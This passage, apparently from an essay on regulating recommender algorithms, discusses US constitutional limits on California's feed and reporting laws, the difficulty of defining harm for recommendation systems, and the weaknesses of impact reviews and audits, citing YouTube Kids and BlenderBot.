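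Such laws face a constitutional objection that European ones do not. The First Amendment protects companies from some requirements to speak, and a mandatory report is a form of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a temporary order that barred California from requiring businesses to assess and reduce potential harm to children. The same court found that another California law, which required platforms to report their policies on hate speech and misinformation, was probably unconstitutional.

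In late 2024, a federal district judge let California's limits on algorithmic feeds for minors take effect while a lawsuit over them continued. The judge based the decision on a distinction between parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view, such as content moderation, and functional parts, such as optimisation for time spent. On this reasoning, a state has more freedom to regulate a feed that only maximises viewing than one that applies an editor's judgement. But many feeds do both. A company that subtracts points for low-quality news has added a judgement about content to a formula that otherwise counts clicks, and it might argue that the whole formula deserves protection.

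### Who decides what counts as good

Liu and Dean point out that an accident is less clearly defined for a recommender than for a self-driving car, whose engineers can agree that a collision is one. Even if everyone agreed that a feed shouldn't make its users more depressed, the company would have trouble telling whether it did, because it mostly observes clicks and viewing time rather than moods. Liu and Dean want ethicists, designers, users and lawmakers to work out the limits together, and users to have more ways of giving feedback.

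Some of the people most affected can't give useful feedback. Liu and Dean describe how YouTube's service for children relied on viewers to flag disturbing videos, although a young child may not recognise a video as disturbing or know how to report it. The company later turned to creators it had approved in advance. A review based only on users' recorded reactions would have repeated the mistake of relying on viewers to report problems.

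Teams may also treat the review as paperwork. The BlenderBot report lists those affected as Meta, the chatbot's users and members of the public who might read about it, which is accurate but wouldn't help anyone design a better chatbot. Numerical triggers and outside audits make empty answers harder to give. An auditor can confirm that abuse reports rose by 9%, within the agreed limit of 10%, but this doesn't show that 10% was the right limit.

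Gilbert and colleagues hope in their white paper that designers of safety-critical algorithms will become more like civil engineers, with public certification and standards set by government agencies. Bridge builders, however, already agree on what counts as failure. For a comment weight, the practical question is often who can demand a review. In the specimen, moderators can, but residents who appear in posts and don't use the app have no way to complain, even though they are listed among the people affected.
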